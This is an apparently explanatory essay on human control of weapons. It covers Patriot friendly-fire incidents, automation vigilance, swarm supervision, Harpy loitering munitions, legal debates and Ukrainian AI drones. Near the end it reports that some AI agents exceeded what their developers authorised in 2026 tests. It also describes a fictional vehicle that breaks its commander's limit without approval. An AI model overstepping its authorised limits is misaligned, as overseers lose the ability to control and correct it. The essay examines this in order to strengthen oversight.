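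The standby rule was a sensible attempt to put a person back in control, but it failed because setting the machine to "ready" didn't do what the director expected. A supervisor can't predict what his orders will do if he doesn't know what mode the weapon is in.

### What the inquiries blamed

US and British officials emphasized different causes. US Central Command said the failed transponder led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder as one cause, along with Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, and the planning of aircraft routes. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented its findings to Parliament, said no single cause was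 to blame.

The Defense Science Board pointed out that Patriot's settings, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, fitted this war badly. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile it engaged.

With so few real targets, even a very low error rate does a lot of damage. American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 sorties, those two wrong shots are an error rate of only about one in 20,000.

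Hawley mostly blames the Army as an institution, which had trusted the system naively and hadn't prepared its crews to oversee it. He was not a neutral judge, since he had been giving this warning for years, but an investigator who read his 1992 paper after the accidents told him that he had predicted everything. The Army's own board was at least as harsh about the training. It criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

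### What changed afterwards

In the quickest reform after White's death, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing at anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get that authorisation, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more Iraqi missiles came. The Air Force still controlled Patriot's shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

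Britain recommended that aircrews check their IFF with a controller after every take-off, and that the cockpit have a warning for any failure of the Tornado's IFF system. The US Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and added more oversight of firing decisions. It also began training crews on situations like those of 2003 and teaching them how to question the computer's classification of a track.

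The Army also tried moving the decision to fire to a larger command post, because two people in a van could no longer make it well enough. Hawley watched a 2006 test of this arrangement and was alarmed that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent." He thought the training beforehand had been poor, which makes it hard to judge the command post itself. In 2017 he wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

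### Why watching is so hard

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had been working on this problem for decades.

Attention fades when almost nothing happens. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge drew on earlier vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. A supervisor's shift may last eight hours. If a false track appeared once in every 2,000 hours of watching, an operator working full time would see about one a year, and could finish a posting without ever stopping a mistaken shot.

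This gets worse when the machine works well. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. It is closely related to automation bias, but a supervisor can make this mistake just by looking elsewhere, without accepting any particular advice from the machine.

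People who watch a machine do a task also understand less of what is happening than people who do it themselves. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had worked with full automation were less aware of their situation and slower to decide once they were on their own. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced this loss of awareness. In this literature, "out of the loop" means that a supervisor has lost track of events, not that the weapon works without a supervisor, so a person assigned to supervise a weapon "on the loop" can still be out of the loop in this sense.

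Operators can also lose skills they don't practise. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had let some of the skills operators need to keep track of aircraft "atrophy". The crews of 2003 weren't careless, but their training hadn't prepared them well for a sky full of aircraft.

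Finally, because software handles the ordinary cases, the supervisor has to handle the hardest ones, with little time and little recent practice. Bainbridge argues that the most reliable automation may therefore need the most investment in training, because its operators so rarely have to do anything. Hawley writes that it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. In his experience, officials readily counted a "warm body" at the console as human control.

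### When the supervisor should leave the machine alone

Supervisors can also intervene too much. Hawley accepts that in a large missile attack, operators who don't trust the automation may hold it back and let missiles through.

How much a supervisor helps depends on how many of the machine's targets are real. In the example below, the supervisor stops half of the wrong shots and 1 percent of the right ones. Those rates are invented, but the engagements in the second column are the American ones from 2003.

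| | Heavy missile attack | Iraq war, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 1,000 | 11 |
| Wrong ones | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong shots the supervisor stops, on average | 0.5 | 1 |
| Correct shots the supervisor stops, on average | 10 | 0.09 |

In the heavy attack, the supervisor lets 20 missiles through for every friendly aircraft saved, which could easily lose more lives than it saves. In the 2003 war, a supervisor with the same skills would probably have saved one of the two aircraft with almost no added risk. Training crews to trust the system made sense for the war Patriot's designers had in mind, but it was a serious mistake in a war with 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. A force has to work out which of these situations it is in and be ready to change the setting when that changes.

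### How many machines can one person supervise?

Patriot crews supervised one system at a time. A person in charge of a group of drones has to divide their attention as well. Researchers who study robots estimate how many machines one person can handle, the span of control, with a formula for what they call fan-out:

**fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time**

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. If a drone needs 30 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 300 seconds, each cycle lasts 330 seconds, which is enough for the supervisor to give 11 drones 30 seconds each. If the drones can work alone for only 60 seconds, the cycle lasts 90 seconds and the supervisor can handle three.

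These numbers apply only if the supervisor switches between drones instantly. If the supervisor needs another 30 seconds to work out what a drone has been doing, the interaction time rises to 60 seconds.

| Neglect time | 30 seconds of attention | 60 seconds of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 11 drones | 6 drones |
| 60 seconds | 3 drones | 2 drones |

The formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If 11 drones need help at once, the last one waits five minutes. This is likely in an attack, because drones sent against the same convoy tend to arrive together.

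The larger problem is that fan-out was devised to measure how many robots a person can keep usefully busy, but a supervisor of weapons has to stop a wrong attack before it lands. A drone that selects a lorry 500 metres away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour will hit it in 18 seconds. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to assess the situation can't stop even that one drone in time, yet the formula could still give a fan-out of 11 if the drones usually cruise for five minutes between decisions. A better test for weapons is whether the supervisor can notice a bad choice, understand it and cancel it before impact, including when several drones choose at once.

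### What swarm trials have tested

In 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the last field exercise of a programme on swarms for fighting in cities. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams and colleagues estimated the workload of one team's commander during the exercise. The commander completed missions at an Army training site, directing a mixture of ground robots and drones, but the workload estimates often crossed the threshold for overload.

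So one person can get useful work out of 100 robots, far more than you would expect from the table above. The commander managed this by giving orders to groups and leaving the details to software. But completing a mission is much easier than noticing that one of the robots has picked the wrong doorway. To test supervision, a trial would have to plant such errors and count how many the commander stopped in time.

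Combat use has been more modest. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. A typical attack involved three drones and a crew of three. The software let the drones coordinate when to strike, but people still decided whether to attack. That is one person per drone, which is fewer than the three to six people CSIS counts for a single small drone but far more than one person for every 100 weapons.

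### Slowing the weapon down

The simplest remedy is to require an operator's approval to fire by default and allow automatic firing only for attacks that leave no alternative. The Defense Science Board recommended something close to this for Patriot when it asked for more operator involvement and control.

Setting the mode by type of target, with automatic fire against missiles and human approval for aircraft, wouldn't have saved either aircraft in 2003. Patriot had classified both as missiles, so the same mistake would have triggered automatic fire.

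ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Its 2026 proposal cites research, including a laboratory study of automated driving, to argue that people can't grasp a situation in under about three seconds and keep improving until about seven. A minimum like this is easy to check, but the proposal exempts time-critical defences, the main kind of supervised weapon in use. The minimum also wouldn't have helped the crew in the Tornado case, who had a minute, according to the British inquiry, but no reason to doubt the screen.

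Any pause should end with an explicit order to fire at a particular track. In the F/A-18 case, switching a launcher to ready both prepared the weapon and released it. Separate controls for these two steps, with the current mode displayed beside them, would have made the director's mistake much harder to make.

### Alerts that demand a check

A console could also interrupt the supervisor when the evidence conflicts, and require a specific answer before firing. In the Tornado case, it might have warned that the supposed missile was following a published route for returning aircraft and that one set of IFF codes was missing. In the F/A-18 case, it might have shown that no other type of sensor had detected the supposed missile.

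One incident from the war suggests how valuable outside information can be. The Register (2004) reports a witness's account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, who burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot!", evidently because he knew something that the people inside didn't.

Alerts stop working if there are too many. An operator who has dismissed 200 harmless warnings this week will probably dismiss the next one. The system should issue alerts only for contradictions that would change the decision, and crews need practice with cases where the warning is right. Checking an alert also takes time. According to the British account of the Tornado, there would have been time for a ten-second check, but the ship had only six seconds to spare.

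### Orders to a whole group

Group orders let one person direct more machines. If a 30-second order moves ten drones, each drone takes three seconds of the supervisor's time. But a mistaken order also reaches all ten. "Bring your launchers to ready" was a group order, and it released a missile because the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten.

It therefore makes sense to treat stopping and attacking differently. One command should be able to stop every drone at once, since the worst result of stopping is usually a missed opportunity. Permission to attack should cover a single target or a small, clearly defined group. This limit gives up some of the speed that makes swarms attractive, because the supervisor must again approve the most important decision.

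### Returning to hold fire

Weapons can also be designed to stop by themselves. A supervisor might authorise automatic fire for ten minutes or two engagements, after which the weapon holds fire until someone renews the permission. Trains have long had a similar safeguard, a handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. For a drone hunting lorries, the time limit or engagement limit adds protection with little drawback, as long as supervisors don't start renewing the permission by reflex. A ship under attack could be hit if its defences switched off, so its permission should expire once the radar shows no more incoming missiles.

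Patriot could have spent very little of the 2003 war in automatic mode. If each of the nine real missile engagements had required ten minutes in that mode, the total would have been 90 minutes in 30 days, or 0.2 percent of the time. Limiting its use this way would have greatly reduced the chances of an automatic shot at a passing aircraft. It might not have saved Nathan White, though, because a report of an incoming ballistic missile would make a crew switch automatic mode back on.

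## What can go wrong when no person can intervene?

Supervising a weapon requires a working radio link and enough time to use it, and a force may have neither deep inside enemy territory. When humans are out of the loop, they still choose the weapon, program it, and decide when and where to launch it, but they cannot control it after launch.

### What a force gains

If a weapon works without a link to an operator, an enemy can't stop it by jamming that link. The weapon also doesn't have to wait for an operator's answer, so it can start its attack on a radar that transmits for only 20 seconds. And the enemy has no operator to find and kill, which is a danger for drone pilots in Ukraine because their radio signals can give away their position. Terminal guidance already gives some Ukrainian drones part of this protection, though a pilot normally picks the target first.

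Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, expected jamming and the speed of future combat to push the United States into giving up human approval. They also expected autonomy to reduce staffing, citing an estimate that one Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, needs at least 55 people, though an autonomous version would still need mechanics. Both worked in the international law department of the US Naval War College but wrote in a personal capacity.

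They also argue that a machine doesn't have to protect itself. Soldiers at a checkpoint who fear a bomb may shoot at a car that fails to slow down. A force could program a machine to hold its fire until someone attacked it, and risk only the machine.

### Harpy

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, in this case a radar, and then dives into it. Its crew launches it from a vehicle behind the battle zone. It then flies to the target area by itself and can circle there for hours. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concludes that the last human decision is the launch, so nobody chooses which radar the Harpy attacks.

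The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, disputed this. In 2015 it told Saxon that a person was always in the loop when its weapons acquired a target, and that current systems did not have the loitering mode. But in its promotional material it described Harpy as "detecting and attacking emitting targets" over many hours, and said that several could suppress the radars across a wide area. That description is clearly of an out-of-the-loop weapon. Still, the company had reasons to reassure a legal scholar and to impress buyers, so neither statement proves how a particular air force uses its Harpies.

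Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapon had left the drawing board, which is hard to reconcile with Harpy, a weapon that dates from the early 1990s. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) still think it would be difficult to name one in successful use. The disagreement is partly about how much a machine has to do before it counts as fully autonomous. Harpy's task is easy compared with recognising a lorry full of soldiers, because a military radar broadcasts a distinctive signal and few civilians own anything similar.

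Even so, the radar's signal is the same whether the antenna is on a hospital roof or in the desert, so it contains no information about who is nearby.

### Unfamiliar conditions

When nobody can approve or stop an attack, the last check is the weapon's own ability to recognise targets, even in conditions its testers never tried. For example, a drone that learned to recognise launchers from summer photographs may have to identify them in snow during its first real attack.

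Saxon points out that software fails because its design doesn't fit the situation, not because it wears out like a mechanical part. He cites the inquiry into the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996. Its engineers had reused navigation software from the Ariane 4, where it worked well. The new rocket picked up sideways speed much faster, so one number grew too large for the program to handle, and the navigation computer shut down. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight.

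Michael Santoro, a professor of management, thinks this kind of worry applies to people too. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he imagines soldiers who see a white van and know only that a reported threat involves one. He asks why one frightened, overloaded person would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data.

Schmitt and Thurnher give a real example of such a failure. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew close to a pair of helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, decided they were Iraqi, and shot them down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks, and all 26 people aboard died.

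These are good reasons not to assume that a person would have caught the machine's mistake. But a puzzled person can wait and ask someone, while recognition software can give a confident answer about something it has never encountered. And while the F-15 pilots made their mistake once, every copy of a program would make the same mistake whenever the same conditions came up.

### Deception

An enemy who captures a drone can test disguises on it until one works, then use that disguise against every drone with the same software. The enemy can also create false targets. A cheap transmitter that imitates a radar could lure a Harpy away from the real radar, or towards a building whose bombing would serve the enemy as propaganda. If six drones in a row dived into the same empty shed, a supervisor might notice and hold back the seventh, but without a supervisor the seventh would dive into the shed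 too.

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that fighters have posed as civilians for centuries, and nobody calls a rifle unlawful because its user can be fooled. Banning weapons that an enemy can deceive would also reward the deception. This is a fair answer about the law, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the seventh drone will hit the shed.

They regard tampering as the one real risk of losing control, since a hacker might turn the weapon on its own side or on civilians. Having no radio link removes one way to hack the drone during flight. An enemy could still corrupt the software before launch, or broadcast false satellite-navigation signals so that the drone searches for targets in the wrong place.

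### After the launch

The commander's information gets older while the weapon flies. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of a result the commander didn't expect, and generally the less reasonable the decision to use it. For example, a force may have studied when people in an area usually go to market or to prayers, but people change their routines, especially in a war.

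Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each hour that something makes the planned attack wrong, such as families sheltering beside the launcher. The chance that this has happened rises to 19 percent after four hours and 46 percent after 12.

Once these weapons are launched, nobody can call off the attack in response to new information, as a supervisor could. If a ceasefire starts at three o'clock, drones launched at two with four hours of fuel can keep attacking until six, and perhaps restart the war. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but it lands within a minute or two at a place someone chose, while these drones hunt for hours and pick their targets after launch.

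Surrender is a similar problem. The law already forbids attacks on people who have surrendered. But if a radar crew leave their set running and walk out with a white flag, a weapon that detects only radio signals cannot detect their surrender.

### Who is responsible?

Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that there was no fair and effective way to hold anyone legally responsible for a fully autonomous weapon's unlawful acts. Schmitt and Thurnher call this a false premise, because somebody programs the weapon and somebody launches it. An operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers into a place where the two mix. A commander who ordered the attack commits the same crime, and a commander who knew about it and did nothing is also criminally responsible. Schmitt and Thurnher would not hold designers responsible for war crimes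 unless the designers had specifically designed the weapon to commit one.

Santoro thinks engineers, purchasing officers and senior leaders should also be accountable, to degrees that depend on whether they made an honest mistake, were negligent or did wrong deliberately. Military justice already makes these distinctions for soldiers.

In the hard case, everyone behaved reasonably. The engineers tested the drone properly and the commander chose a quiet area, but the drone destroyed a bus because of a combination of light and dust that nobody had foreseen. Schmitt and Thurnher's test is whether the commander's decision was reasonable given what was known. Here it was, so nobody committed a crime. The same can happen when an ordinary bomb's guidance fails, but the less predictable a force's weapons are, the more deaths there could be for which nobody is criminally responsible. The state could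 still compensate the families, and investigators could still ask who approved a weapon that performed so badly in dust.

### Why the weapons aren't unlawful in themselves

Schmitt and Thurnher base their main legal argument on the difference between a weapon and its use. A rifle is lawful, although shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. A weapon is unlawful in itself if it causes needless suffering, if nobody can aim it at a military target, or if nobody can control its effects, as with a contagious disease.

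Autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon fail any of these tests. The rule on suffering concerns what the weapon does to the person it hits, not who or what selected that person. On aim, Schmitt and Thurnher compare autonomous weapons to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991. Scuds were so inaccurate that firing them at cities was plainly unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. A weapon fails the test only if it can't spare civilians in any of the circumstances it is intended for. On this view, even a machine that can't tell a tank from a bus may lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert, if its users can keep it there. A machine intended for fighting in cities would have to tell civilians from combatants.

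Each use of a lawful weapon must also be lawful. One rule, proportionality, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software can estimate the harm from blast and building data, but the advantage depends on context. A tank firing at your troops matters more than one parked far behind the front. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that people set a cautious limit before launch, such as one expected civilian death per tank in intense fighting, and that the weapon not attack if its estimate exceeds that limit.

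They read another rule, on precautions, more strictly than the rest of their argument might suggest. A force may not use an autonomous weapon if another readily available weapon would achieve the same aim with less harm to civilians. It has to send a crewed aircraft, for example, if the aircraft could do the job as well and kill fewer bystanders without much added danger to its pilot.

This is a convincing case against calling the whole category unlawful. But every step depends on the commander being able to predict how the weapon will behave in a particular place.

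### The Red Cross and unpredictability

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doubts that commanders can know this. These weapons fire when something around them matches a generalised target profile, such as a shape or a signal. According to an ICRC position paper (2026), this means the user can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. The commander therefore has to judge whether an attack is lawful without knowing these details.

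The ICRC wants to ban only some autonomous weapons. One of its officials said in August that prohibitions were essential for two categories, one of which is unpredictable weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). In a working paper for the current treaty talks, the ICRC also asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly.

The ICRC (2026) argues in an advocacy paper that newer AI makes the problem much worse, and singles out non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input. It is plausible that such AI makes the problem worse, because testers can run a deterministic program twice and get the same answer, but they need many runs to find out how often a non-deterministic one goes wrong. Only tests of a real weapon could show how much less predictable it would become.

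The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schmitt and Thurnher would also reject a weapon that nobody can direct at a military target, and the prohibition that the ICRC has recommended since 2021 covers how a force uses a weapon as well as how engineers design it. Covering use makes sense for Harpy, because a commander can predict the result fairly well when sending one over a desert with two known enemy radars, but would be guessing over a port with coastguard radars and an airport nearby.

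### A thousand weapons with one flaw

Unpredictable behavior is more dangerous when many machines run the same program, because they share its faults. Suppose a force launches 1,000 drones and each has a 1 percent chance of making a wrongful attack. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will attack wrongly. If they all share one flaw, and there is a 1 percent chance that the day's conditions trigger it in all of them, the average is still ten, but on average 99 days in 100 will pass with no wrongful attacks and on the remaining day all 1,000 drones will attack wrongly.

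| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 | 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

The shared flaw is also harder to discover. Independent errors would give investigators about ten cases to study after the first day. But if the shared flaw has a separate 1 percent chance of being triggered each day, there is a 74 percent chance that the force gets through 30 days without a wrongful attack. After such a month, its commanders would have good reason to think the drones were excellent.

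The Ariane 5 rocket had this problem on a small scale. Its backup navigation computer ran the same software as the main one and failed for the same reason, a fraction of a second before it.

Wood (2026) adds in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a network can spread one system's failure to many others. Drones that share what they detect could all act on one drone's mistake, even if they run different programs.

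A person supervising drones who sees the first few go wrong can order the rest to stop. When no one can intervene, protection has to come before launch. If the force divided its drones equally among four programs with unrelated flaws, the average number of drones that go wrong would stay at ten. The chance of some disaster would rise to almost 4 percent, but it would nearly always involve 250 drones instead of 1,000. The force could also launch 50 drones, find out what they hit, and only then send more. That would limit the first disaster to 50 drones, but the enemy would have time to react between waves.

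### Control before launch

People can control a weapon they can't call back by limiting what it can do. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes a 2020 list of controls by the ICRC and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Some restrict the weapon itself, including its type of target and how long and over what area it operates. Others restrict the surroundings in which it is used, for example to places without civilians. The rest concern the user's ability to supervise and intervene, which this design removes.

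The ICRC's working paper would limit the types of target to military objectives "by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as a tank or an air-defence radar. A bridge or a civilian lorry can become a lawful target because of how the enemy is using it, but a person has to judge that at the time.

The effects of limiting a drone's search area and its search time multiply. Suppose a drone hunts for four hours in a square 20 kilometres on each side. If its commander cuts the side to ten kilometres and the time to one hour, the drone has a quarter of the area for a quarter of the time. If civilian vehicles turn up evenly across the area, it will come across one-sixteenth as many. It will also come across one-sixteenth as many launchers, if those are spread evenly too. Tight limits therefore reduce the chance of finding a target much less when the commander already knows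 roughly where it is than when the drone has to search for it.

Santoro also proposes that people decide in advance how to balance the risk of attacking something harmless against the risk of missing a real threat. For example, a force might set its software to attack only at 99 percent confidence that the target is a threat. He thinks doctrine and political leaders should set that balance, because individual operators under pressure will not do so consistently.

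### Commanders and handlers

Two proposals from 2026 redefine the human role to suit machines that act alone. Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They borrow from mission command, in which many Western armies give subordinates a purpose and limits and let them work out the method. A machine would receive the same kind of order and act within those limits.

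They illustrate this with a fictional unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The commander approves when the message arrives, and the soldier reaches surgery.

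Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. An armed drone that behaved the same way would be alarming, because its software would be deciding, when nobody could object, that the commander's broader purpose justified exceeding a limit. An order to a weapon has to specify which limits the weapon may never exceed, whatever the purpose.

Wood, a philosopher, compares people who work with opaque AI to the handlers of military dogs. A handler doesn't know exactly how a dog thinks but has learned from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and is responsible for letting it off the leash. Wood wants handlers to help train an AI system, try to trick or break it, and refuse to use it where it would be too dangerous. This proposal is more demanding than most, and it would teach the person who launches the weapon about its weaknesses.

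The comparison with dog handlers is weaker for weapons that nobody can recall. A dog handler is usually close enough to call the dog back, and works with a single dog whose behavior changes little from week to week. A drone handler might launch 200 copies of a program that its manufacturer has just updated. Wood wants handlers to have a say in retraining, which would help, because otherwise they could be blamed for changes they never saw.

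### What advance limits can't cover

A limit on target type works only if the software identifies targets correctly. If a drone mistakes a bus for a launcher, an order to attack only launchers won't protect the bus. Limits on area and time are more reliable because they don't depend on recognising anything, though false navigation signals can make the drone apply the area limit in the wrong place. But these limits won't protect the bus if it enters the permitted area during the permitted time.

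Grounded Curiosity argues that human decisions made earlier can't substitute for control during use. Even Santoro, who trusts design more than last-minute approval, wants people to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong and to step in when it does. His scheme therefore needs a communications link, which a weapon that is truly out of the loop lacks. The nearest equivalent for such a weapon is inspecting the results after each wave.

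Tests outside the military raise another worry. In 2026, some general-purpose AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their developers had authorised during tests. A Harpy reacts to one kind of signal and has no general ability to look for other ways of completing a task, so these results don't show that it might start attacking ships. They also don't provide an error rate for any weapon. But they do weaken Schmitt and Thurnher's confidence that machines exceed their limits without a malfunction only in Hollywood films, at least if forces put similar models into weapons and give them broad missions in ordinary language. A written instruction to stay inside an area would then be poor protection. A small fuel tank, or a separate timer that disarms the warhead and that the model can't alter, would work even if the model didn't follow the instruction.

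## Does each step make the next one hard to refuse?

Gradualists expect a force to stop at whatever stage the evidence supports. Others doubt that it could stop, including people who otherwise disagree about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns of "a dangerous slide from which there is no return" and calls for a treaty. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief expresses concern that the United States is adapting too slowly, but it also argues that militaries have been crossing the line in small steps for forty years.

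A series of steps is a slide if earlier steps, or some steady pressure, make later steps harder to refuse. A force can also take two steps for unrelated reasons, which wouldn't be a slide. Four mechanisms could cause a slide.

| Mechanism | How it would remove people | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Operators lose the link, so software takes over more of the attack | Units let drones choose targets where jamming is heavy, but not elsewhere |
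| Numbers | A force has more machines than its people can supervise | The share of attacks that people approve falls as drones per operator rise |
| Speed | A side that waits for approval loses to one that doesn't | Units lose fights because approval took too long, then stop requiring it |
| Institutions | Commanders come to treat review as delay | Forces cut checks without new evidence that the software is accurate |

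The war in Ukraine is the best test of all four. Both armies heavily jam each other's signals and copy each other's ideas, and Ukraine is short of soldiers.

### From piloted drones to terminal guidance

Early in the war, a pilot usually steered a small attack drone by radio all the way to its target, and the link often failed just before impact. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Pilots also had to cope with hills that blocked the signal, video that arrived two or three seconds late, and their own side's jamming.

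Terminal guidance takes over after the pilot has found a target. In one Ukrainian system that Bondar saw, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target vehicle. One algorithm then tracks the vehicle while another flies the drone. The add-on module, a camera and a small computer, costs $50 to $100.

Developers took up the idea in 2023, according to Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026), but it took years to spread. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted that year. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range drones and in spring 2026 on longer-range ones.

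Bondar's interviewees reported a large improvement in success rates:

| Final approach | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Typical pilot, steering by hand | 10–20% |
| Highly skilled pilot, steering by hand | 30–50% |
| Terminal guidance | 70–80% |

At a 15 percent hit rate, a unit uses about seven drones per hit, and at 75 percent it uses one or two. CSIS summarises the gain as three to four times, which fits only the upper end of the range for typical pilots. The software's hit rate is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of a highly skilled pilot. Nobody measured these rates in a controlled trial, and some of the interviewees make the equipment. A hit means coming within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so a drone can hit a tank without destroying it.

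Newer figures are no more reliable. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) gives success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptor drones. That is a best case from a Ukrainian government outlet, and it concerns drones that attack other aircraft.

Software seems to be better at steering a drone to a target than at finding one. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (April 2026). The high hit rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a drone would do if it also had to choose the target.

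### How much does jamming force?

Terminal guidance can reduce the pressure to remove the operator. Bondar reports that drones in combat lock on from about a kilometre away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 25 seconds from there to reach a 300-metre jamming bubble and 11 seconds to cross it. The operator has chosen the target before the drone enters the bubble, so a short-range jammer is no reason to let software choose it.

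The pressure is much greater if the link fails before anyone has found a target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. That would take the human out of the loop. But the expert expects operators to stay, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could develop a fault and threaten civilians or its own side.

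Fibre-optic cables are an alternative that keeps the operator in control, because the pilot has a clear picture until impact and can still turn away from a bus. Russia adopted fibre-optic drones early and, as Euromaidan Press notes, used its centralised industry to produce them in large numbers. Common spools hold only 10 to 20 kilometres of cable, so these drones are practical near the front but cannot reach a lorry 150 kilometres behind it.

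At that distance, Ukraine uses drones such as the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy. According to Forces News, the Hornet navigates across the front by comparing the ground below with stored maps, and contacts its operator only once it is far behind Russian lines. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov said in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (June 2026) that his unit had fitted its drones with Starlink satellite terminals and other links. The drone can therefore fly without an operator where jamming is worst, and a person can reconnect to it before the attack.

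Even the satellite link can break when the drone dives. A former drone operator quoted in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* says target lock is also useful then, because the drone can finish an attack its operator began.

The Azov officer also estimated that electronic warfare makes up only about 10 percent of Russia's efforts against drones. The rest includes nets, interceptor drones, and soldiers with shotguns posted along the roads. A net can stop a drone whether or not it has an operator. The figure is one officer's estimate of effort, not a count of drones lost, but jamming clearly isn't the only obstacle.

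### Has a drone killed people it chose itself?

The most specific claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian company Aero Center. He told New Scientist that in a test about two years earlier, ten quadcopters had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator" mode. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* summarises his account. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then searched a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Kokhanovskyy says piloted drones later inspected the area and found that a couple of soldiers and a truck had been hit.

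Nobody has independently confirmed this. There is no video of the attack, and Kokhanovskyy's company works in the industry that would benefit. Drones sent afterwards could find bodies, but in such a heavily contested area it was hard to tell which weapon had killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) therefore treats the test as reported rather than established. The evidence for an earlier possible case, involving a Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, is weaker still. A UN report in 2021 suggested that the drone might have attacked autonomously, but no deaths were confirmed.

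Ukraine's attack on Russian airbases in June 2025 is harder to classify. Ukraine says that when some of the drones lost their signal, software kept them on their planned routes, and the warheads armed automatically on detecting targets. People had chosen the airfields and knew what kinds of aircraft were parked there. It isn't clear from that account whether a person had selected each aircraft.

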